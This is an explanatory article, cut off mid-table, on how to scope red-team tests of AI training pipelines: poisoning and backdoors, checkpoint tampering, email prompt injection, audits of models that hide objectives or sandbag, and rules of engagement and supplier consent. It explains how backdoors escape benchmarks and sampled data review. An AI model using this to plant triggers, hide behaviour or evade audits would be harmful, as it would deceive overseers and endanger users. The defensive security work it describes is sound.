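# Scope and boundaries of red-teaming AI development pipelines

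## What red-teaming an AI development pipeline means

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The group aims to improve security by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

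An AI development pipeline is everything that turns data into a usable model: the collected text, the training runs, the tests, the software that packages the result, and the outside suppliers. In most published "AI red-teaming," testers only try to make a finished model misbehave. Red-teaming the pipeline means attacking the process that produces the model. This matters because someone who can alter the training data or swap a file may never need to attack the finished model directly.

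The "red" in red-teaming comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency brought the idea into computing with teams that assessed the security of classified systems. Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025), but few other people in AI knew the term before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A year later, the term appeared eight times in a US executive order on AI (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024).

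### One model, from data to release

In a hypothetical case, a bank wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions, and a developer trains the model for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, divides building such a system into sourcing data, pre-training, post-training and integration. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, adds deployment and later monitoring, and notes that the steps often overlap and that different developers sometimes carry out different ones.

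The developer's engineers begin by downloading text from across the web, and data workers clean it, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. The people who wrote that text also influence the model, although none of them works for the developer, and anyone can join them by publishing a web page. This is the usual route for data poisoning, which means changing training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025) requires only that the adversary control "part of the training data", which can be a tiny part. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on data that included altered documents. The attack worked at every model size they tried with 250 such documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest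 model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The models Souly and colleagues trained wrote gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt and ordinary text otherwise. A hidden behaviour like this is a backdoor, and the input that sets it off is the trigger. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted at this early stage survives the realistic safety training that comes later, so the 250 figure shows how easily an attacker can plant one but is little evidence of how long it lasts.

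The next stage is pre-training, in which the developer's engineers run the collected text through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. If the developer rents the chips, the provider's staff maintain them. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task.

During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment, so that they don't have to start over after a crash. An intruder who can overwrite a checkpoint can change the model without touching any data, an attack that NIST classifies as "model poisoning". Testers can use checkpoints to save money. For a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues took a public checkpoint from halfway through the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and resumed training with poisoned data, so they didn't have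 to pay for the first half.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for desirable outputs and penalties for bad ones. At this stage, the bank's assistant learns to stick to banking and to refuse to help with fraud. Post-training takes a lot of human labour, and developers often get the examples from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of tampering with the public web.

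During evaluation, in-house or outside testers put sets of questions to the model, and the developer alternates between training and testing until the results meet the specification. These tests cover only the inputs that the testers thought of, so they can miss a backdoor trigger, which is designed to be an input that testers would not think of.

During packaging, software engineers connect the model to a chat window, a filter for harmful requests and answers, and, in this case, the bank's account records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system at this stage, classing GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with an interface, content processing and web access. Much of the connecting code comes from free public libraries whose maintainers answer to neither the developer nor the bank, and Majumdar and colleagues count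 compromised libraries among the significant ways for attackers to get in.

Then the bank releases the assistant to its customers. The pipeline continues after release, since developers often fine-tune released systems further, and each update gives an attacker another chance.

A red team tests poisoning attacks on an isolated and usually smaller copy of the pipeline, not on the real training run, so that a successful attack harms no one. Security testers already do this. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) describes tests on a staging environment or a copy of the model, so that the testers do not corrupt the live one. The *Singapore Consensus* describes experiments on the curation of pre-training data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback, which is a strong reason to use a small copy even where a large one would be safe.

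### Three activities with one name

NIST's glossary defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws in an AI system. The wording closely follows the 2023 executive order and is broad enough to cover an attack on any part of the bank's assistant. Feffer and colleagues compared practices called AI red-teaming and found no agreement on the purpose, the target or what should happen to the results. The target matters most to someone commissioning a test, and there are at least three possible targets.

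In the most familiar kind of red-teaming, testers send a model prompts it should refuse, and a person or a second model judges each reply. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that this rate describes a single session and may differ in another, so they suggest repeated runs. All six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined targeted finished models or chat products.

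Other teams attack the application around the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, the assistant follows them, and the summary contains a malicious link. The attack works because language models have difficulty distinguishing their operator's instructions from the text they are processing, and because the application feeds strangers' text to the model. A tester who looks only at the model will miss the application's part in the attack.

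Red-teaming the pipeline targets the systems and accounts used to develop a model, such as the data store, a contractor's upload account, the training code and the folder of checkpoints. The team tests whether someone with a given level of access could change the resulting model, and whether anyone would notice. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams should work across a system's whole life cycle, which they divide into seven stages, and they criticize current practice for focusing too narrowly on flaws in models.

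The research literature partly supports them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming in computer security. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the preparatory work of a security engagement, such as scanning for weak points, or an attack on conventional software. A training pipeline is conventional software that produces an AI model, so neither group fully covers it. Published papers are only a rough guide to practice, though, because companies disclose little about their internal testing, and some may well attack their own pipelines without saying so.

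Penetration testing, benchmarking and auditing are related to red-teaming and often share its name. A penetration test, as Harguess and Ward use the term, tries to break chosen components within a narrow scope, whereas a red team pursues an attacker's objective by any route the rules allow. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions, so it measures only the harms that someone has already defined. An audit checks an organisation against stated requirements. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning that people may tell a red team less about possible weaknesses if the team is treated as auditors.

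### One tampered dataset, three tests

Suppose a contractor slips 250 altered examples into the bank assistant's fine-tuning set of 100,000. After training on them, the model helps with fraud when the trigger is present but correctly refuses when it is absent.

A team that probes a backdoored model's answers will probably pass it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used roughly 800 models with planted backdoors to study a defender in this position, who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to fear but has never seen the training data. In one seven-billion-parameter model, the strongest backdoor against refusals made the attack succeed on 64% of harmful prompts with the trigger and 1% without it, so a team that lacked the trigger would see only the 1%. Some of the models also complied often without the trigger. In one with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 79%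 and 45%. A team would have objected to releasing that model because its refusals were weak, but would have had no particular reason to suspect tampering.

Ordinary benchmarks are little better at revealing backdoors. Across four standard tests, the average accuracy of the backdoored models stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' average. Scores on a test of truthfulness moved by up to 10%, and Hughes and colleagues recommend watching them for signs of tampering. The bank probably couldn't do this, because they measured the shift against a clean version of each model that they had trained themselves, and the bank has no clean version for comparison.

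Hughes and colleagues tested whether they could find the trigger by searching for it directly. Methods that adjust a prompt step by step, using the model's internal signals, never recovered it. A cruder method did better. They added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens (words or fragments of words) and ranked them all by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This was easier than a real search because the trigger was certain to be on the list. A list of single tokens would miss a trigger that is a long phrase or a topic, and Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers are subtler than the ones they planted.

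A team that attacks the application may discover that a customer can hide instructions in a message and read someone else's balance, which the bank needs to know, but it will find the backdoor only by luck. The team may still learn something relevant to the backdoor, because a filter that blocks advice on fraud will block that advice whether or not the model is sound. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if the controls around them are good enough. But the tampered model remains behind the filter, and the developer may sell it to another customer who has no filter.

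The pipeline team starts from the contractor's upload account. Working on a replica, it submits marked examples and observes how the developer's checks handle them. Suppose the only check is a reviewer who reads 100 examples at random. If 250 of 100,000 examples are altered, each example the reviewer reads has a 0.25% chance of being one of them, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or about 22%. If the set had only 10,000 examples, with 250 still altered, that chance would be 92%.

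The check therefore gets weaker as the dataset grows, but as far as anyone can tell, the attack stays just as effective. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Whether the model learned the backdoor depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. A developer who hears this from its red team learns where it is vulnerable and roughly how much more reading it would take to fix that, which neither of the other teams could have told it.

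The pipeline team's work also has limits. The team has shown that a contractor could tamper with the data, but not that one has. Finding the 250 examples already in the real dataset still requires searching that dataset or the model. Results from a small replica may not carry over to the full-sized run. The team also does not test for ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an untampered model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The bank's customers can start trying these on the first day.

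## How the scope of an engagement is written

Before a red team attacks anything, the people commissioning the test and those carrying it out write down what the team may attack, by what means and until when. Security testers worked this way long before language models, and in 2008 NIST published a template for rules of engagement, the agreed limits on how testers may act. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an undated essay from the AI Research Center, lists the template's headings, from purpose, personnel and schedule to incident handling, data handling and signatures, and adapts them to AI. The essay reports no experiments, so its advice is based on argument and security practice.

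A hypothetical travel insurer wants a model to draft replies to claims. Its engineers download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy. They fine-tune it on chips rented from a cloud provider, using example letters from a data vendor that delivers 20,000 a month. The insurer has hired a small outside red team for four weeks.

### The decision and the attacker

The scope starts with the decision the result will inform and the name of the person who will make it. Without a named owner, as the essay points out, a team can produce a compelling report that nobody has to act on. "Find out whether our training data is safe" is a poor request because no result would settle it. The insurer's head of data has a narrower decision to make, which is whether to keep relying on the automated checks that screen each delivery or also pay people to read the letters.

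A decision this specific also determines how big the test must be. Suppose she will keep the automated checks only if she can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one tampered delivery in 20. Checks that missed exactly 5% would catch *n* test deliveries in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59, so the team needs 59 test deliveries without a miss. Ten without a miss would show, with the same confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

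Even a set of checks that missed only 1% of tampered deliveries would fail this rule about 45% of the time. She could instead allow one miss in 93 deliveries, which gives the same assurance but takes more work. Both rules assume that the deliveries differ enough to count as separate trials and that they resemble what a real attacker would send.

The second assumption depends on the threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. Feffer and colleagues, in their list of questions for planning a red-teaming exercise, distinguish tests that illustrate a few weaknesses from tests that search widely and tests that measure one particular risk. Organisers of the public exercises they studied mostly chose broad threat models, hoping for varied findings. The findings were not always varied, because some testers with limited time kept returning to the same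 kind of harm that was easy to produce, and harder kinds may have gone untested.

A pipeline team without a threat model could make a similar mistake. It might find a weak password on the first day, spend the month inside the cloud account, and tell the head of data nothing about the letters. She therefore specifies an attacker who wants the model to recommend paying certain false claims. The attacker has one vendor employee's login, can alter up to 250 letters in a delivery, knows roughly how the checks work, and can't reach the cloud account. The 250 figure comes from Souly and colleagues' experiments with a different kind of backdoor, so it is only a starting point.

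### The exact version and systems

Calling the target "the model" is too vague. The essay's list for a finished application includes the model version, system instructions, filters, user permissions, memory and connected tools. A pipeline needs more entries, such as the base model's weights, the training code, the dataset version and the settings of the intake checks. If an engineer loosens one of those settings halfway through the test, the results from before and after the change come from different systems, and the head of data can't combine them.

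If everything is frozen, though, the frozen version goes out of date. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the testers assess something different from what the company releases. The insurer accepts this risk. Its engineers copy the pipeline into a separate cloud account, record the version of each part, and agree to tell the team about any change to the original.

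The scope also lists what the team must leave alone. At the insurer, this includes the vendor's computers and the cloud provider's infrastructure, since the insurer can't authorize attacks on systems it doesn't own. The replica has no internet connection, as a precaution against escapes like the one in July 2026, when tests reached outside systems.

### What the testers can see and change

Researchers usually grade access by how much of a model's inner workings testers can see. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access also shows them some of the inner workings, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and often lets them fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access shows them all the internal signals and gives them more control over training.

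Charnock and colleagues combine this scale with two others, information and time. Their lowest level pairs black-box access with basic facts, such as which topics the developer excluded from the training data. The highest pairs white-box access with a detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer selected them. For the time scale, they cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with so little time can rarely design new methods or rerun failed tests, so they find mainly the obvious weaknesses.

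These levels suit tests of a finished model better than tests of a pipeline. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically covers the weights, training procedure and source code but not the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. That access only lets a tester read them. The insurer's imagined attacker adds data by slipping letters into a delivery. None of Charnock and colleagues' levels lets a tester add a record to a company's data store or replace a checkpoint, so a pipeline team has to list its write permissions separately.

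*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) provides the closest evidence on how much access helps someone looking for tampered data. It studies companies that let customers fine-tune a model on uploaded data, which some customers use to remove the model's safeguards. An AI agent audited eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and gave a risk score from 0 to 10 each time. The table shows the share of audits of malicious fine-tunes that raised an alarm when the threshold was set to allow false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless ones.

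| What the auditor could use | Detected |
|---|---|
| Prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data and prompts | 20.3% |
| The training data, prompts and the standard set | 35.6% |
| The training data, prompts, a set adapted to the suspected attack, summaries of the whole dataset, and a tool for running code | 56.2% |

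Prompting alone worked poorly because many of these models misbehaved only when a request took a particular form, such as a cipher. An auditor who had read the training data could work out the form and try it.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the false-alarm rate rests on only 100 audits of five harmless models, so a single audit changes it by one percentage point. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, detection with the full set of tools fell to 6.2%, while a smaller set without the summaries and the code tool reached 45.3%. The gap between prompts and data is more reliable. Across all thresholds, an auditor with only prompts scored a malicious fine-tune above a harmless one about 56% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with about 85% for an auditor with only the data.

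Experiments with human auditors are smaller. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show how much of the difference in results came from the teams' access and how much from the people on them.

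In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) changed how much access the same auditors had to the same five models. Some of the models deliberately underperformed on tests, and the auditors had to identify them. They classified one of the five correctly using prompts and the models' internal signals, and two when they could also train the models. Guessing would get two or three right on average. The extra access exposed a model the auditors had missed, but they still wrongly flagged harmless models that behaved oddly.

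AuditBench is the strongest evidence against simply buying more access. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator examine each one with different tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best prompting tool. Tools that read the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on those trained more strongly not to confess. The investigator often followed false leads from noisy tools or didn't use tools that would have helped. A client could therefore pay for white-box access and get little from it if the team hasn't practised using it.

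No tool in AuditBench gave the investigator the training data, so these results don't show that the data is unimportant. The best prompting tools also needed more than a chat window, such as the ability to send the model raw text or choose the first words of its reply. "Prompt access" in a scope could mean a chat window or this fuller access, and the testers should find out which before they quote a price.

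Researchers also disagree about how hard backdoors are to detect. Charnock and colleagues think they are very hard to detect with black-box access, even for someone who has the full dataset. Egler and colleagues' auditor, with the same access and data, detected some by spotting the trigger in the data and trying it on the model. But the trigger in their example was a conspicuous string, and they expect subtler ones to escape detection. The insurer owns both the letters and the fine-tuned weights, so it has little reason to withhold either. The team may read all of this but may write only to the replica's inbox for deliveries.

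### Permitted methods and how to word them

Testers who don't know what they may do will either hold back from useful attacks or invent their own limits. Written permission also affects their legal position. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions for a security engagement that is a good model, with a few rules that leave plenty of room for invention. The organisers, at the AI security company Gray Swan, let professional testers do almost anything within the target environment except destructive actions such as deleting data. Testers had to document that such an action was possible instead of carrying it out. They could restart a machine if an attack required it, but had to stop and ask if an action seemed more likely to cause harm than to provide value.

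The insurer's team may alter letters in copies of old deliveries and try any means of getting the copies past the checks. To learn whether the tampering would have worked, the team fine-tunes the replica on only the deliveries that the checks miss, which saves most of the training cost. It may not trick the vendor's staff into giving up passwords, because the threat model already assumes that the attacker has a login.

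The wording of instructions can change what testers find, quite apart from what it permits. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions:

- how specific the subject was, how long the instructions were, and whether they included examples or definitions of harm;
- the expertise required, the target and how testers reached it, the limits on conduct, and each tester's role;
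- the scoring, the format of the findings, the limits on time and resources, whether testers worked simultaneously, and the incentives.

Engagements with human testers lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of professional work.

They then ran a simulation in which a language model rewrote each of five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the replies, and 20,812 were usable. The table shows the attack success rate for each property of the instructions.

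| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the effect of detail varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For psychological harm, success fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7% as the instructions became narrower. It fell throughout for autonomy, from 19.2% to 15.3%, and for physical harm, from 14.6% to 12.5%. Feffer, Qian and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals from a well-guarded model, while narrowing the subject in other areas leaves the attacker fewer ideas to try.

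They also compared these effects with the effect of changing the target model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to roughly 20% and 21%, respectively. The kind of harm that a client names in the scope can therefore matter almost as much as the model under test. The main patterns held when a leading commercial model wrote the attacks, and when the researchers added one to the targets. For that target on its own, however, length made no detectable difference.

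The experiment supports the findings on detail better than those on length, examples and definitions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues set the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the original instructions. Only two of the five sets of instructions had examples and only two had definitions, so something else about those sets may explain the difference. Dropping definitions from a scope on this evidence would be a mistake. One proposed explanation for the result on definitions is that a formal definition makes a model more likely to refuse. That would not apply to a human team trying to get letters past a filter, and the team needs a definition of success to score its results.

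The study applies to pipeline tests only by analogy, because the review left out conventional cybersecurity exercises and every simulated attack aimed to get a harmful answer from a model. The study used even the Gray Swan instructions as raw material for attacks on chat models. Its lesson about interpreting results probably carries over. If the insurer tells its team to look for altered letters and the team reports nothing wrong with the training code, that mostly reflects the instructions, so the team should attach them to its report.

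### Data, stopping and contacts

If careless handling lets one of the altered deliveries into the insurer's actual training set, the red team will have poisoned its own client's data. The team therefore keeps a register with a digital fingerprint of every altered letter. When the test ends, an engineer who isn't on the team searches the real data store for those fingerprints. The letters may also include customers' medical and bank details, so the team works from deliveries with the personal details removed. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each tester's role requires, and logs of who opened what. They also point out that evaluators who work for several companies can unintentionally carry one client's secrets to another.

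The team needs to know beforehand when it must stop. Otherwise, as the essay observes, whichever tester is at the keyboard decides. The insurer wants an immediate halt if a test letter turns up outside the replica or if the replica connects to an outside address. It also wants a pause if the team finds signs that someone has already tampered with a past delivery, because further experiments on those files might destroy evidence. The essay recommends settling in advance whether testers may keep exploring a severe weakness once they have confirmed it. The insurer allows further exploration only inside the replica.

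A stop rule is of little use if nobody can be reached to apply it, so the scope should name someone who can halt the test at any hour, and a deputy. That person also has to be able to tell the insurer's security staff, within minutes, whether an alarm comes from the red team or from a real intruder. Otherwise, the staff may shut down a legitimate test or, worse, ignore a real attack because they assume it is the test. The people who run the intake checks don't know which deliveries are tests, because they might watch those more closely if they did.

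### Reporting and retesting

The team and the client should agree on what counts as success before they see any results. The essay argues that "concerning" and "unsafe" are conclusions and can't serve as measurements. At the insurer, a miss is a delivery that contains altered letters and passes every check. For each miss, the team records the versions, the date, its access, what it changed, what the checks did and whether a second attempt gave the same result. The details of a successful method go into a restricted annex, because a dishonest employee at the vendor could use them.

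Readers can misinterpret both successful and failed attacks. A successful attack shows that the failure is possible under the tested conditions, but not how often it happens. If every attack fails, the team has shown only that its methods didn't work. NIST made a similar distinction in a pilot programme where 51 red-teamers tried to get AI applications to reveal protected information. It said the exercise was not designed to imitate real-world use, and it studied realistic use separately.

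Feffer and colleagues' questions also cover what happens afterwards, including who will fix each problem and how anyone will know the fix works. If the scope leaves this out, an engineer may block only the altered delivery in the report and consider the problem fixed, although a slightly different one would still get through. The insurer reserves five days of the team's time for a retest, using deliveries the engineers haven't seen. It will also rerun a smaller set whenever the checks or the vendor's format change, because the original result applies only to the version the team tested.

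### A completed scope

The insurer's scope might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to keep relying on automated checks or pay people to read deliveries as well. Owner: head of data |
| Threat model | Someone with one vendor employee's login who can alter up to 250 of 20,000 letters, knows roughly how the checks work, and wants false claims paid |
| Versions | Base weights, training code, dataset and check settings as copied on the first day, each with a recorded fingerprint |
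| Systems in scope | The replica's delivery inbox, intake checks and fine-tuning job |
| Systems out of scope | The real pipeline, the vendor's computers, the cloud provider's infrastructure, and any tampering already present in the base model |
| Access | Read: past deliveries without personal details, check code, training code, weights. Write: the replica's inbox only |
| Permitted methods | Altering copied deliveries, evading the checks, fine-tuning the replica on deliveries that pass |
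| Forbidden methods | Deceiving staff, using real customer data, destructive actions, connecting to the internet |
| Data handling | Register of altered letters, accounts that expire after four weeks, independent search of the real data store at the end |
| Halt | A test letter outside the replica, or any outside connection |
| Pause | Signs of earlier tampering, or personal data in the files |
| Contacts | Head of security and a deputy, reachable at all hours; named contacts at the vendor and the cloud provider |
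| Time | 20 working days, five of them for the retest |
| Measure | Tampered deliveries missed, out of at least 59; any miss means hiring readers |
| Report | Main findings to the head of data within a week; methods in a restricted annex; instructions attached |
| Retest | New deliveries after any fix; a smaller set after each change to the checks or the vendor's format |

The exclusion of the base model is the entry most open to dispute. The engineers downloaded the model from a public site, and if someone had already planted a backdoor in it, the insurer could pass all 59 trials and still release a compromised assistant. Testing for such a backdoor would take different methods and probably a different team. The head of data leaves the base model out because it has no bearing on whether she should hire readers. Someone else at the insurer has to decide, without help from this test, whether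 to trust the download.

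## Which pipeline stages are in bounds and who can permit a test

The travel insurer's scope stopped at the systems it owned, and most pipelines have similar boundaries. To find them, a client needs to list the stages in its pipeline and, for each one, name someone with the right to permit an attack on it.

### Three maps of the pipeline

Majumdar and colleagues give the widest list, with seven stages from the first idea for a system to its disposal. They treat red-teaming as critical thinking as well as attack, so a team can work through some of their questions in a meeting.

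Inception is the stage before anyone has built anything. The team asks whether the problem needs AI, how the project might affect different groups of people, and how an adversary might exploit the result. The client should also state what the system must never do. If the insurer writes down that its model must never recommend paying a claim that lacks a policy number, later testers have a definite rule to try to break.

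During design, the team works from diagrams. It looks for places where someone could corrupt or intercept data moving between components, examines the risks of each outside component, and checks that the plans include monitoring. The insurer's team might notice that a vendor's login lets someone replace a delivery after the checks have run. That flaw is easier to fix in the design than in a running system.

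At the data stage, the team asks how the organisation collects and stores data, who can change it, and whether anyone can trace a record to its source. The team also asks which people the data leaves out, whether someone could re-identify supposedly anonymous customers, and how much the system relies on a single outside supplier. The insurer's test with altered letters belongs to this stage.

Development covers the training code, model files, libraries and engineers' tools. The team checks who could change any of them without permission, and whether an interrupted training run or a corrupted file might weaken the model without anyone noticing until it fails. In deployment, the team looks for chances to tamper with the finished model on its way to the servers that run it, and checks whether the service keeps partly working when an update fails.

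Maintenance begins once customers are using the system. The team asks whether monitoring would reveal a slow change in the model's behaviour, and whether false alarms are so common that staff have stopped reading the alerts. It also asks whether the people who handle incidents could tell tampering from ordinary drift, the loss of accuracy as the world comes to differ from the training data. At retirement, the team asks what survives in backups, which other systems still depend on the old model, and whether its replacement can do everything it did. The insurer's old claim letters contain medical details, which remain just as sensitive in a forgotten backup.

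Majumdar and colleagues propose the framework but report no trial of it. They concede that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI systems, partly because those systems behave probabilistically. The framework's breadth also makes it hard to apply in full. A small team that tried to cover all seven stages in four weeks would probably cover none of them well, and few clients want a hired red team to decide whether the project should exist.

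NVIDIA's AI red team, made up of security specialists and data scientists, divides the same pipeline into eight phases: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end-of-life. The most useful difference is the separate evaluation phase, which Majumdar and colleagues don't include. This matters because someone who can edit the test questions or the scores may be able to get a tampered model approved.

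NVIDIA's team also separates four kinds of work: reconnaissance, ordinary software flaws, model-specific flaws (such as poisoning), and harm and abuse. A client could combine the two lists into a grid of 32 boxes and mark the ones it is paying for. But the team warns that the phases are so interdependent that a break-in at one is likely to affect others. A scope covering one phase should therefore state whether testers may follow an attack into the next.

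*Development-time threats*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, groups poisoning by where the attacker gets in. An attacker can tamper with the data, with the model or code inside the developer's own environment, or with a trained model before the developer receives it. An attacker can poison data in at least five places: the developer's storage, the transfer into storage, the data supplier, a supplier that trains a model on the data, and the live system, if it learns from user input. This is the most useful of the three maps for planning a test because each of these places has an owner.

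OWASP also points out that AI engineers need real and often sensitive data in their development environment, whereas other software developers typically test with made-up data. A security team that usually treats the development environment as a safe place to experiment could expose customers' records, so it needs a separate replica for its tests.

### Whose permission counts

A developer can permit attacks on what it owns, such as its data store, training code and checkpoints, but the permission must come from whoever is responsible for the part being tested. OWASP's contributors count other departments of the same company as possible suppliers, since data and models may pass between them. If the insurer's claims department owns the letters and the head of data runs the training job, both must agree to a test that involves the letters and the job.

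The insurer can't permit tests of its suppliers' systems because it has bought a service and doesn't own the equipment or employ the staff who provide it. Other customers may share the same machines, and they haven't agreed to a test.

Longer supply chains make consent harder to get. OWASP's contributors describe a fine-tuned model whose base model came from vendor A and was trained partly on data labelled by vendor B. A customer may have a contract with vendor A and never have heard of vendor B, and vendor A can't consent on vendor B's behalf.

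The easiest time to get consent is before signing the contract. OWASP's contributors suggest judging suppliers partly on how well they cooperate with audits, and writing security expectations into the agreement. The insurer could ask its data vendor to allow one test a year, on agreed dates, of the accounts that prepare its letters. Labelling firms and the companies that run model registries (sites that host models for download) would have to give the same kind of consent.

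If the vendor refuses, the insurer can still examine whatever the vendor sends. OpenAI does something similar with the suppliers' software it uses, and its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, from September 2025, covers the flaws its staff find.

The insurer can also hold a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined incident without touching any system. In one scenario from NVIDIA's team, an organisation has left a store of production models open to the public, and someone has changed the files. The staff must work out who is responsible for the models and whether those people would notice the change.

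Cloud providers publish standing rules, so customers rarely need to negotiate each test. Since June 2017, Microsoft has let customers of Azure, its cloud service, run penetration tests on their own resources without advance approval. Its guidance as of June 2026 says an outside red team needs explicit written permission from the customer, and "Microsoft doesn't grant authorization on the customer's behalf." Microsoft may interrupt even a valid test, so it advises testers to keep the permission within reach. For Azure in China, Microsoft requires approval and at least seven days' notice.

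Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, may also run penetration tests on their own resources without approval, but may not test AWS's services themselves. As of July 2026, however, AWS classes red-team exercises as simulated events, for which the customer must submit a request describing the plan, its risks and the desired outcome. Two similar engagements could therefore need different paperwork depending on what the client calls them, so submitting the request is safer.

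AWS's standing permission applies only to listed services, according to its *Vulnerability Reporting* page as of September 2026. Connect Customer, a managed service, is not on the list, and AWS does not support customer penetration tests of it. A developer that trains models on a managed service should check the list before testing, because the provider owns more of what the team would touch than it does when the developer rents bare machines.

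As of June 2026, Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* says that customers don't have to notify Google before testing, but their tests may affect only their own projects. Google also distinguishes its own services from those that partners run on its platform, giving as an example a data-preparation tool that Trifacta operates and secures. A red team would presumably need Trifacta's permission to attack the tool itself.

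Nobody can give permission to poison the public web, which the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists as a risk alongside direct tampering with data. A red team could plant altered pages on a website it owns, but other developers could collect those pages too, and the team couldn't recall their copies.

Planting false entries in an encyclopedia could also mislead its readers. The volunteers who edit it could agree to a test of how quickly they catch such entries, but they can't agree on behalf of readers, or of developers who download the text before the entries are removed.

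Some public datasets are only lists of links. OWASP gives the example of LAION-400M, a list of web addresses for images, where the content at an address can change after the list is compiled. A developer can safely test whether its own software notices such a change by making a private copy of the list, pointing some of the links at pages that only its software can reach, and then altering those pages.

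Open-source packages are easier to test because anyone can take a copy. A team may attack its own copy of a library, or put an altered version in a private package registry to see whether the developer's checks catch it. Uploading that version to the public registry would endanger everyone who installs it, even if the library's maintainer had agreed to the test.

The table below applies these distinctions to the seven stages. A client should usually expect these answers, though a contract or local law may change them.

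| Stage | Asset and its owner | Usual status | Acceptable test or substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Plans and requirements: developer | In bounds | Discussion of how an adversary could misuse the system |
| Design | Diagrams and access rules: developer | In bounds | Tabletop exercise |
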